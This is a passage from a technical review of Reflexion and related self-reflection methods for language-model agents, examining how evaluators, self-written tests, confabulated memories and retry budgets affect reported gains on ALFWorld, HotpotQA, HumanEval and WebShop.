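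*GEPA* (2025) keeps the weights frozen. A model reflects on a few attempts, proposes changes to the prompt and tests them before relying on them. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Lessons written in ordinary language can therefore compete with changes to the weights. But Reflexion, unlike GEPA, adds every reflection to its memory without testing it first.

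### ALFWorld: a hand-written rule

The three main sets of experiments use different evaluators, and the results depend heavily on the evaluator. In ALFWorld, the game reports when the agent has reached the goal. Shinn and colleagues wrote a simple rule that ends an attempt and counts it as failed if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions.

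The first condition catches the loops that ReAct agents tend to fall into. The second is cruder because some games may take even an expert more than 50 steps, so it can end an attempt that was going well. Both conditions signal only that the agent should stop, and the reflection model has to work out why from the trajectory.

With this rule, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 games (97%) within 12 trials. A game counts as solved if any trial succeeded. On the first trial, before any reflections, the agent solved 63%, or about 84 games. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, count 50 games in the published logs that needed at least one reflection, which agrees with this figure. Later trials solved the other 46.

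A cumulative score rises even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.63, this reaches 98% after four attempts. Retrying works much less well in practice, because games differ in difficulty and an agent tends to repeat its mistakes in the hard ones. The same ReAct agent without reflections reached only about 75%.

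So luck alone doesn't explain the 97%. But comparing it with the 71% that Yao and colleagues reported for ReAct would be misleading, because ReAct had only one attempt at each game. The agent never replays a game it has solved, so the score doesn't measure how reliably it could solve the game again. Outside a simulation, a reset may also be impossible, as when a household robot breaks a mug on its first attempt.

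### HotpotQA: the stored answer

For HotpotQA, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with the stored correct one and reports whether they match exactly. This is oracle feedback, because someone asking a real question wouldn't have the answer to compare with. Shinn and colleagues tested ReAct agents, and also gave models the relevant Wikipedia passages and asked for a chain of thought. These were the percentages of 100 questions answered correctly:

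| Model | ReAct | ReAct with Reflexion | Chain of thought with passages | The same with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 30 | 55 | 60 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 39 | 51 | 68 | 80 |

The paper labels these scores pass@1, but an agent using Reflexion could answer the same question several times. With this evaluator, it retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall from one trial to the next.

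When a question has only two possible answers, marking one incorrect also reveals the right one. One printed example asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model answered Doherty, which was marked incorrect. On the second trial, it wrote that each had been a member of seven bands but still concluded that Craig had been a member of more, which was marked correct.

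Even when there are more options, being told that an answer is incorrect can account for much of the improvement. In another question, the agent had to name the best-known role that one of the actors in the film *Grown-Ups* played in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* It searched for Gorden Kaye, who starred in the comedy but not in the film, and gave the name of his character. In the printed reflection, it recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which it had just done. On the second trial it searched for Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and found the right role, so the reflection can't have led it there.

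Exact matching can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. The reflection model then has to explain an error the agent didn't make, and the agent can succeed next time just by rephrasing its answer. Some of Reflexion's gain on HotpotQA may come from such rephrasing. Shinn and colleagues tried matching answers by meaning instead, but this also produced wrong verdicts, and people would have had to check them.

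The lamp's location was already in the first trajectory, so an agent that could reread the trajectory might not need a reflection. The code that Shinn and colleagues published can give the agent its last trajectory, a reflection on it, both, or neither. In the paper's experiment on whether reflections add anything to the trajectory, with the passages provided, adding a reflection raised the score by 8 points over keeping only the last trajectory.

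The 8-point difference is eight questions out of 100. If we treat the two runs as independent, its margin of error is about 13 points, so the result is suggestive at best. But it is one of the paper's few results that separate the effect of writing a lesson from the effect of remembering the attempt.

### Programming: tests the model writes itself

Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests for use between attempts, so that only the final program would go to the official tests and the programming scores would count as pass@1. The model reasons about what to test and writes unit tests with descriptions. The system discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six. It runs the program on these tests, and if one fails, the model reflects and revises the program.

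These are the results with GPT-4, in percent. The last two columns show how often a program was correct, depending on whether it passed the model's own tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Correct when its own tests passed | Correct when its own tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 99 | 40 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 | 87 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 84 | 51 |
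| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 84 | 59 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 | – | – |

Reflexion became well known for its Python result on HumanEval. The gain of 10.9 points is about 18 of the 164 problems, more than chance would easily explain. The doubling on LeetCode Hard is much less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 solved three problems without Reflexion and six with it. That benchmark has 40 difficult problems, all of which appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

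On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues blame false passes, in which a wrong program passes the tests the model wrote, so the agent stops and submits it. Programs that passed these tests were still wrong 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If the first program is wrong but passes the tests, Reflexion submits it unchanged, as GPT-4 would have done on its own, so Reflexion misses a possible gain without scoring below the baseline. Unless the lower score came from chance differences between runs, Reflexion must have turned some correct programs into wrong ones.

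A possible explanation is in the last column, which shows that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests were actually correct. Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word, where only *a*, *e*, *i*, *o* and *u* count. A correct program returns 0 for "rhythm". If the model has written a test that expects 1, the program fails, and the model has to write a reflection explaining a bug that doesn't exist. It might then change the program to count *y* as a vowel, which would make the program pass the model's test but fail the official ones.

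Shinn and colleagues prefer such false failures to false passes, because the model may notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone. The MBPP result suggests that the model didn't do this often enough.

Across the four benchmarks with test data in the table, Reflexion's gains were larger where the tests better separated correct programs from wrong ones. The gap between the last two columns measures this separation. It is 59 points for HumanEval in Python, 50 for HumanEval in Rust, 33 for MBPP in Rust and 25 for MBPP in Python. Reflexion's gains follow the same order, at 10.9, 8.0, 4.5 and −3.0 points. With only four cases this could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the quality of the evaluator largely determines how much Reflexion helps.

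The evaluator may not have been as independent as the paper describes. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that Reflexion checked programs against the hidden official tests before repairing them. That would have protected correct programs from unnecessary changes and inflated the HumanEval score. But Reflexion's MBPP score fell below the baseline, which is hard to explain if the official tests protected every correct program.

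### Tests without reflections, and reflections without tests

Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections in turn to find out which part of the method mattered. They used the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, a language whose compiler prints detailed error messages.

| Version | Problems solved | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 30 | 60 |
| Reflections without tests | 26 | 52 |
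| Tests without reflections | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 34 | 68 |

Without tests, the agent can't determine whether a program is already correct, so it reflects and revises on every iteration, and some of the changes make the program worse. With tests but no reflections, the agent receives the test failures and has to find and fix the error in a single step. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the model's revisions didn't fix them.

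Shinn and colleagues conclude that debugging by trial and error, without an explanation in words, is ineffective on harder programming tasks. That is too strong a conclusion from an experiment in which the full method solved four more problems than the version without reflections. If we treat the runs as independent, the margin of error on the difference between two of these scores is about 19 points. All four versions attempted the same problems, so the true margin may be smaller, but repeating the experiment could still change their ranking. The drop without tests does have a clear mechanism, and it fits the MBPP results.

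### Why better models can make their own tests less useful

Chen and colleagues examined whether stronger models solve this problem by writing better tests. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models. Each model wrote ten tests per programming task, then revised its program if any test failed. The study had no separate step for writing a reflection, so it tests Reflexion's evaluator and not the full method.

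On HumanEval, GPT-4o gave the right expected output in about 90% of its tests. But one wrong test is enough to fail a correct program, and only 59% of its sets of ten were correct throughout. (If the errors had been spread evenly, the figure would have been about 34%, or 0.898¹⁰. The errors must cluster on particular problems.)

GPT-4o's tests did so little good because its first program was already correct for 92% of the problems. At most 8% of the programs needed fixing, while 41% of the sets of tests contained an error. Even if every wrong program came with a faulty set of tests, roughly 33% of the problems would still have a correct program and a test that rejects it. These false alarms would outnumber real failures by about four to one. As a model gets better at writing programs, a larger share of its test failures will be false alarms, unless its tests improve even faster.

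The effect on scores was clearest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it revised its programs using the details of failed tests it had written itself, its HumanEval score fell from 94.5% to 87.2%, a net loss of 12 problems. With the official tests, two rounds of the same procedure raised the score to 97.6%. The model could evidently use correct feedback well, but it often changed a correct program to satisfy a faulty test it had written.

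When the tests were wrong, less detailed feedback did less damage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 93.3% after two rounds when it learned only that its program had failed. Without a wrong expected output to aim for, the model is freer to keep its existing program. When the tests were correct, more detailed feedback helped.

Self-written tests worked better on harder problems, where more of the programs were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds of pass-or-fail feedback. None of the other three models improved overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when the feedback included details.

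Chen and colleagues also tried running the program on the model's test inputs without using its expected outputs. The model saw how the variables changed as the program ran and judged for itself whether anything was wrong. This avoids the false alarms, and GPT-4o's score rose from 92.1% to 93.3% on HumanEval after one round and from 91.5% to 92.9% on MBPP after two. The gains were small, and not every model improved on every benchmark.

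### WebShop and weaker models

Reflexion didn't help on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues ran a ReAct agent with reflections on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't useful.

The Reflexion paper suggests that the difficulty with shopping tasks lies in the search engine. In ALFWorld, the observations show the agent which objects and places it can try next. Wikipedia searches don't have to be very precise. But a shopping site may return the wrong products for an ambiguous query, and the agent then has to try a very different one. The paper concludes that Reflexion can't solve tasks that require a lot of exploration. A failed purchase also gives the agent little to reuse, since the trajectory often contains nothing like the note that the lamp is on desk 1.

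Later results on WebShop are mixed. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B without additional training and gave ReAct and Reflexion equal numbers of attempts. Over three attempts, Reflexion's cumulative success rate rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, and ReAct's rose from 3.1% to 4.5%. These rates are too low for the difference to mean much, but reflections clearly didn't make the agent succeed often. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 28.8% of requests with Reflexion and 19.5% with ReAct. Reflexion always involves more than one attempt, so if ReAct had only one, as is usual, some of that gain came from the extra attempts and not from the reflections.

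Reflexion also didn't help starchat-beta, an open model much weaker than GPT-4. Over eight runs on HumanEval, the model averaged 26% both with and without the method. Shinn and colleagues infer that the ability to self-correct emerges only in larger, stronger models. Reflexion requires the model to write the tests, diagnose the failure and fix the program, and the experiment doesn't show which of these steps went wrong.

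Above some minimum level of ability, a stronger model doesn't necessarily gain more from Reflexion. In the HotpotQA experiments with ReAct, GPT-3 gained 25 points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 gained 12 each. Unlike starchat-beta, these three models didn't have to judge their own work, because the evaluator checked their answers against the stored ones.

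## When the stored lesson is wrong

A reflection stays in a Reflexion agent's context for up to three more trials, whether or not it is true. If it misdescribes the task, the agent may act on the mistake, fail, and write another reflection that repeats it, which Dixit and colleagues call memory confabulation. This can happen even though every reset shows the agent the correct task again.

### Measuring repetition

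Dixit and colleagues looked for confabulation in the run logs that Shinn and colleagues published with their code. They first measured how often an agent's reflections repeated themselves. If an agent writes reflections *r*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ in one game, its repetition rate is

*RRR* = (number of reflections after *r*₀ that nearly copy an earlier one) / *n*

A reflection is a near copy if it is at least 85% similar to an earlier one, compared character by character. The near-copy rate is the share of reflections after the first that are near copies. Suppose an agent writes five reflections. The second nearly copies the first, the third is new, the fourth nearly copies the third, and the fifth nearly copies the first. Three of the four later reflections are near copies, so the rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" if its rate is 0.5 or more.

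Fifty of the 134 ALFWorld games needed at least one reflection, and 16 of those had frozen memories. These 16 took an average of 7.6 trials, compared with 1.5 for the other 34. Across the 50 games, the rank correlation between repetition and the number of trials was 0.81. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because an agent that has written only one reflection can't have repeated itself. The average of 1.5 suggests that about half or more of the other 34 games had only one reflection. Hard games also give an agent more chances to repeat itself.

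The repetition rate measures how similarly the reflections are worded, not whether they are correct. "The mug is on desk 1" and "The mug is on desk 2" are 95% similar, though only one of them may be right. Dixit and colleagues therefore also checked whether each reflection named the object that the task was about. In the 16 games with frozen memories, none of the 121 reflections named it.

### The mug and the tomato

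In one of these games, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. According to Dixit and colleagues, the agent invented this other task after its first failure and pursued it for 14 trials. They list two other games in which the agent replaced both the object and the destination, and three in which it replaced only the object.

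Their definition of confabulation is broader than these examples. It covers any reflection that doesn't name the right object, even one that might be good advice, such as "I should have searched the cabinets before the drawers". Some of the 121 reflections may have left out the object without being false.

### Did false lessons cause the failures?

The paper's results table gives a number of trials for each of the 16 games in the original logs, and for 12 of them that number is between 2 and 9. Yet the table lists none of the 16 as solved, and according to the text, none were solved within ten trials.

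The 16 numbers add up to 121, the total number of reflections, so each is probably the number of failed trials before the agent succeeded or ran out of trials. The four remaining games have 12, 13, 13 and 14 failures. This matches the Reflexion paper, where Shinn and colleagues report that four games were still unsolved after 12 trials. (They name GPT-3 as the model, while Dixit and colleagues say the logs come from GPT-3.5-Turbo.) So the agent almost certainly solved the other 12 games within ten trials, even though no reflection in its memory named the right object.

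It is hard to see how an agent could do this if its memory was full of instructions for a different task. One possible explanation is a mismatch in the data. The code that Shinn and colleagues released stores reflections by game number, while Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each game's folder. If the two numberings differ, they compared reflections from one game with the task from another, and the tomato reflections may have been written for a tomato task. This is a guess, but comparing each reflection with the task description in its own trajectory would easily test it. It would also help to know how often reflections named the right object in the other 34 games, which the paper doesn't report.

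To test whether the memories did any harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 games again and wiped the memory before every trial. The agent solved only two within ten trials. The table lists 7 and 8 trials for these two games with reflections, and 1 trial for each without. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the reflections had misled the agent in these two games and that the other 14 were beyond the model's ability.

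But the original agent had apparently solved ten of those 14 games within ten trials. Either its reflections helped, or something about the new runs made the games harder. The paper reports no new runs of GPT-3.5-Turbo with ordinary reflections, so its results don't separate the effect of memory from other differences between the old and new runs. The evidence from the two improved games is also weak, because GPT-4o-mini solved both just as quickly with ordinary reflections in its memory.

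### Replacing the diagnosis with a parser

Dixit and colleagues also tried to make the reflections more accurate. They wrote a simple parser that searches the trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating. In the reflection prompt, they listed these failures, such as trying to put the mug in the coffee machine, and told the model not to invent its own interpretation.

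With the parser, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 games, one more than with no memory. In the extra game, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Dixit and colleagues say that the agent had been following a search route from a different room layout, and that the list of failed actions led it to look for another lamp.

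The new prompt also restates the task and includes an instruction to use exact object names, so the model could copy the right object from the prompt. The 86% therefore doesn't show that the parser corrected the model's beliefs. A fairer test would add the task description to the original prompt without the list of failures.

Without the parser, GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but still solved only two games. In one game, it wrote its reflections as numbered lists and then entered parts of its plan as commands, so the game returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine trials.

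The parser did no better on programming. The logs contained four HumanEval problems with frozen memories. On one, the agent wrote nine times that its program failed to update two bounds, but it never identified the input that caused an infinite loop. Dixit and colleagues adapted the parser to report the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four problems both before and after the change, but not the same two.

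It solved both later problems on its first attempt, before it had written any reflections, so the parser can't have helped. It failed the other two problems, including one it had solved before. Its repetition rate on these two rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and 1.00. The reported average still fell from 0.59 to 0.44 because the two problems without reflections counted as zero.

### Does detailed feedback prevent repetition?

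Dixit and colleagues suggest that binary feedback is the underlying problem. An agent that learns only that it failed has to guess which step went wrong, whereas a failed unit test identifies a specific input and output. As evidence, they report frozen memories in 82% of the WebShop tasks they examined, 46% of the HotpotQA questions and 32% of the ALFWorld games, but only 17% of the HumanEval problems.

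The HotpotQA figure is the share of 100 questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, which seems to be a different measure. The table also lists 0.059 as HotpotQA's average repetition rate, but according to the text, 5.9% is how often the agent corrected a wrong answer from one trial to the next. The paper then compares this correction rate with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop, which are repetition rates, where higher is worse.

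The other three benchmarks fit the explanation, but they differ in many ways besides the type of feedback, so the text of the WebShop reflections is more informative. In 56% of the reflections from frozen memories, the agent described what had gone wrong, such as clicking on the wrong item, without working out which size, colour or price requirement it had missed. A list of unmet requirements would have given it something specific to correct.

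### One model as both actor and critic

In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Reflexion to look for repeated mistakes. On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32% with ReAct and 44% with Reflexion. On HumanEval, GPT-4's score rose from 81.7% to 89.4%, close to the original result. Reflexion helped overall, but when it failed, the reflections often restated or defended the original error. Programs kept the same faulty loop or off-by-one error from one attempt to the next. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

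In one HumanEval problem, the function *double_the_difference* should add the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. For the list 1, 2, 3 it should return 1 + 9 = 10. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements. This error seems to come from the function's name. The model then rewrote the whole program to match the reflection, which moved the program further from the correct solution.

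Ozer and colleagues attribute such errors to using one model to act, judge and reflect. Their alternative, Multi-Agent Reflexion (MAR), separates the critics from the actor. After a failure, several critics with different roles, such as a sceptic or a strict logician, diagnose the attempt. They debate for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their conclusions into one reflection for the actor.

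With GPT-3.5-Turbo, MAR scored 47% on HotpotQA, compared with 44% for Reflexion. On HumanEval, it scored 82.6%, compared with 76.4%. The HotpotQA gain is only three questions, far too few to rule out chance. The HumanEval gain is about ten problems, but MAR had up to three attempts at each, while Reflexion seems to have had two. MAR also needed about three times as many model calls. A fair comparison would give Reflexion the same number of attempts and calls.

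The critics aren't independent of the actor in any strong sense, since GPT-3.5-Turbo plays every role. Different instructions may produce different explanations, but the critics will lack the same facts as the actor. The experiment doesn't test whether a different model would be a better critic.

Even good critics can't help if the evaluator is wrong. In one HotpotQA question, MAR had to name a brewery in Escondido, California. It answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the stored answer was "Stone Brewing", so the evaluator rejected it. By the fifth trial, the agent was searching for lists of breweries, and it reached the step limit without giving an answer.

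An agent can also be right to repeat an answer if the evaluator was wrong to reject it. Another question was what kind of magazines *Woman's Era* and *Naj* are. MAR answered "women's interest magazines" on all five trials, and the evaluator rejected it every time because the stored answer included the word "fortnightly".

### Reflection without a single correct answer

HotpotQA and HumanEval have clear standards for a correct answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) studied a task with many possible answers and fixed rules. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a wrong answer that seems right at first. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that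 the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Each new question had to be clear, have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and not copy an existing test question. Of 256 first attempts, 59 (23%) met all the rules. For each failed question, the model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong and advice for itself, then tried again. This raised the average share of valid questions to 44%. As with Reflexion on HotpotQA, the score could not have fallen, because only failed questions were retried.

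Of the second attempts that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the first. A few kinds of fault were so common that about 74.7% would have matched even if the second faults had been drawn at random from the same mix. The models therefore repeated their faults about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

The researchers also had the models replace the failed questions without any written advice. This worked about as well as two of the three types of reflection. The third, an explanation of the failure, did somewhat better. Among second attempts that failed, 88.8% of those without advice repeated the same kind of fault, compared with 84% to 85% of those with advice. This difference is too small to be reliable. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from trying again.

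In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about the growth of lily pads and wrote that it was not part of the test, although it is a standard test question. On its second attempt, the model chose the same riddle and gave the same justification. It had mentioned the rule against copying, but it still broke the rule because it was wrong about whether the riddle was part of the test.

Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them rejected it. Their combined verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some apparent repetitions may therefore come from a judge making the same mistake twice.

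### Lessons that carry over to other tasks

Reflexion discards its reflections when it moves on to another task, which limits the harm a false one can do. Several later systems keep lessons for use on other tasks. ExpeL (2023) compares successful and failed attempts and builds a shared library of rules. Agentic Context Engineering (2025) keeps updating the text the agent reads. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), a model draws general strategies from both successes and failures. The paper reports that this consistently improved performance and reduced redundant exploration.

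Such systems need a way to reject false lessons. In ExpeL, a language model reads trajectories and can vote to agree with an existing rule, so its votes are only as reliable as its diagnoses. Dixit and colleagues argue that two such votes could entrench a false rule and spread it to every later task, but they didn't test this.

A stored lesson can do harm even if it is literally true. In an early experiment in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to find projects on GitLab, a site for sharing code, that its user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars. There were none, so the expected answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no project exceeded the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks that did have matching projects, answered "N/A" each time, and failed all eight attempts at each task.

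In a later version, the lesson writer couldn't see the stored answer, and the system excluded lucky successes when it compared attempts. Unlike the first lesson, the new one included a way to find the answer, which was to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. The developers had changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

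A lesson can also be wrong because the failure behind it was bad luck. Suppose one tool has succeeded in 270 of its last 300 runs and another in 180 of 300. If the first tool then fails once, its success rate falls from 90.0% to 89.7%, which is still much higher than the other tool's 60%. A model that has to explain the failure might still recommend switching to the other tool.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 11 current models and 256 simulated tasks, using instructions adapted from ReasoningBank's code. Each model read about one run and wrote a lesson. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the full record of both tools, the result of the last run and one note. After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the note was the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when the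 note was irrelevant.

The effect was smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could indicate a continuing fault, so switching tools is not clearly a mistake. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed a clear effect, while it was small or absent in the three Claude and two GPT models. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices.

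Part of the cause may be that ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs call for steps to recover from the failure, which assumes that something needs to change. When Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, the rate of wrong choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Reflexion's prompt also calls for a new plan after every failure, so it may lead to the same error, but Nakayashiki didn't test it.

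An agent can also copy errors from the original trajectories (*More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026), so storing those instead of written lessons doesn't avoid the problem.

### Testing a lesson before keeping it

The most direct way to test whether a stored belief does harm is to remove it and change nothing else. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that had spent 30 hours exploring a simulated island and writing notes. Deleting a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance on a later task, while deleting the description of a useful technique worsened performance on the task that needed it. This is better causal evidence than comparing old logs with new runs, because only the deleted note differs.

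An agent can also correct a false note itself if it doesn't trust the note completely and tries the action again. One of the island agents had recorded as a fact that a rock could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height and succeeded.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing each lesson in advance. The researchers added lessons to an agent's memory one at a time and compared its performance with that of the same agent without them. The lessons often helped with very similar tasks, though they could do harm on tasks that looked similar but needed a different approach. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors built up as the agent added more lessons. The researchers' system therefore tests each lesson on the original kind of task, on cases near the limits of where it should apply, and on tasks the agent could already do. It keeps or refines the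 lesson only if the results support it, much as GEPA does with changes to a prompt.

Checking only whether a lesson fixes the task that produced it is not enough, and selecting lessons this way was one of the conditions under which errors accumulated. But such a lesson is still valuable if the agent will face the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports an experiment on 185 tasks that an agent had failed. The agent met each task three more times, with up to two full attempts on each occasion. With stored lessons, it succeeded on all three occasions for 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% when it only retried. After solving a task with the help of a lesson, the agent solved it again on the next occasion 76.9% of the time, compared with 52.4% for retrying alone.

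## Is a reflection better than simply trying again?

An agent that fails a task sometimes succeeds on a second try even without writing a reflection. A success after a reflection is therefore little evidence that the reflection helped, unless the agent is compared with one that retries without reflecting.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an agent has failed 100 tasks. With reflections, it solves 40 of them on the next attempt, but it would have solved 30 by retrying without them, so the reflections added only 10. This comparison is valid only if both versions of the agent start from the same failures and the same evaluator judges both.

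Reflections also cost something. The model has to write each one and then read it, often together with the failed attempt. If a plain retry succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, and retries are independent, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. A retry with a reflection, with probability *p*′ and cost *c*′, is the cheaper way to succeed only if

*p*′/*p* > *c*′/*c*

In the example, *p*′/*p* is 40/30, so reflections are worthwhile if they increase the compute for a retry by less than a third. If they double the compute, two plain retries could solve more of the tasks, up to 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

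A reflection can therefore do better than a plain retry for the same number of attempts, but worse for the same number of tokens. Which comparison matters depends on whether attempts or tokens are more limited. Some tasks allow very few attempts, while a model answering mathematics questions can make as many as its user will pay for.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much of the reported benefit came from the evaluator. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the stored one and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K, from CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions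 about everyday knowledge) and from the Reflexion paper's set of 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models answered without access to Wikipedia. These were the scores, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped by the stored answer | No outside signal, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
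| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the model's answers were checked against the stored correct answer, and fell when they weren't. As in Reflexion's own HotpotQA experiments, this oracle feedback kept the model from changing right answers and let it rule out wrong ones. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two random guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached with its reviews.

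Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes made right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones. How much accuracy fell depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200, when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

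Both sides of a comparison need the same instructions as well as the same evaluator. Huang and colleagues found another unfair comparison in tests of *Self-Refine* (2023), a method in which one model writes an output, comments on it and rewrites it, using a different prompt for each step. When they ran it on a writing task with constraints, the score rose from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the later prompts described the task more fully than the first. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in one attempt, and refining the result lowered the score to 75.1%.

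*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods, including Self-Refine and Reflexion, with a self-consistency vote that generated the same number of tokens, counting every critique and reflection. To estimate how many tokens votes of different sizes would use, Mirzaei sampled 16 chains of thought per question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them. The models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and answered 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method reliably beat the vote in any of 36 comparisons. In ten of them the method did reliably worse, and all ten involved a model inspecting its own output.

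In this study's version of Reflexion, the model evaluated its own answers. The smallest model marked all of its answers correct, so it never wrote a reflection. This reduced Reflexion to a single chain of thought, which is why it did fairly well for the compute it used. Mirzaei therefore added a version that always reflected and retried three times. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this version and Self-Refine scored between 3.6 and 10.1 points below a vote that used the same amount of compute.

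Some of the weakness may fade in larger models. Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of eight answers it had written, and compared its choice with the most common of the eight. On the two benchmarks, the most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 with the largest. None of these models got feedback from a game or a test suite, so the results are only weak evidence about reflection with outside feedback.

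An oracle doesn't necessarily give Reflexion an advantage if the alternative has one too. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) let every method try again after a wrong answer until it succeeded or ran out of budget. Plain chain-of-thought prompting often did better than Reflexion under this rule.

### Repairing programs on a fixed budget

In programming, unit tests provide a more realistic evaluator. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave models the full set of tests for each problem. After a failure, the model read the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repaired program. The alternative was to write new programs from scratch and run them on the same tests. Writing *n* programs and then *m* repairs of each produces *n* + *nm* programs, so the researchers compared the success rate of repair with pass@*k* for *k* = *n*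 + *nm*.

Results depended on how this budget was split between new programs and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems that includes some from competitions, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as the baseline when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once. With two programs and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well. A new program may take a different approach, whereas ten repairs of one program all start from the same idea.

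The gains were modest overall, at most 8% for GPT-4 on APPS. They were larger on hard problems, reaching 34% for GPT-3.5 at competition level. Easy programs are easier both to repair and to write correctly from scratch, so the two success rates rise together and it is difficult to predict which will be higher. Counting programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same general pattern when they counted tokens instead.

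Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared published programming agents with simple retries on HumanEval. They ran each system five times and recorded the average cost of attempting all 164 problems:

| Method, using GPT-4 | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Retry, up to five attempts | 92.0 | $2.51 |
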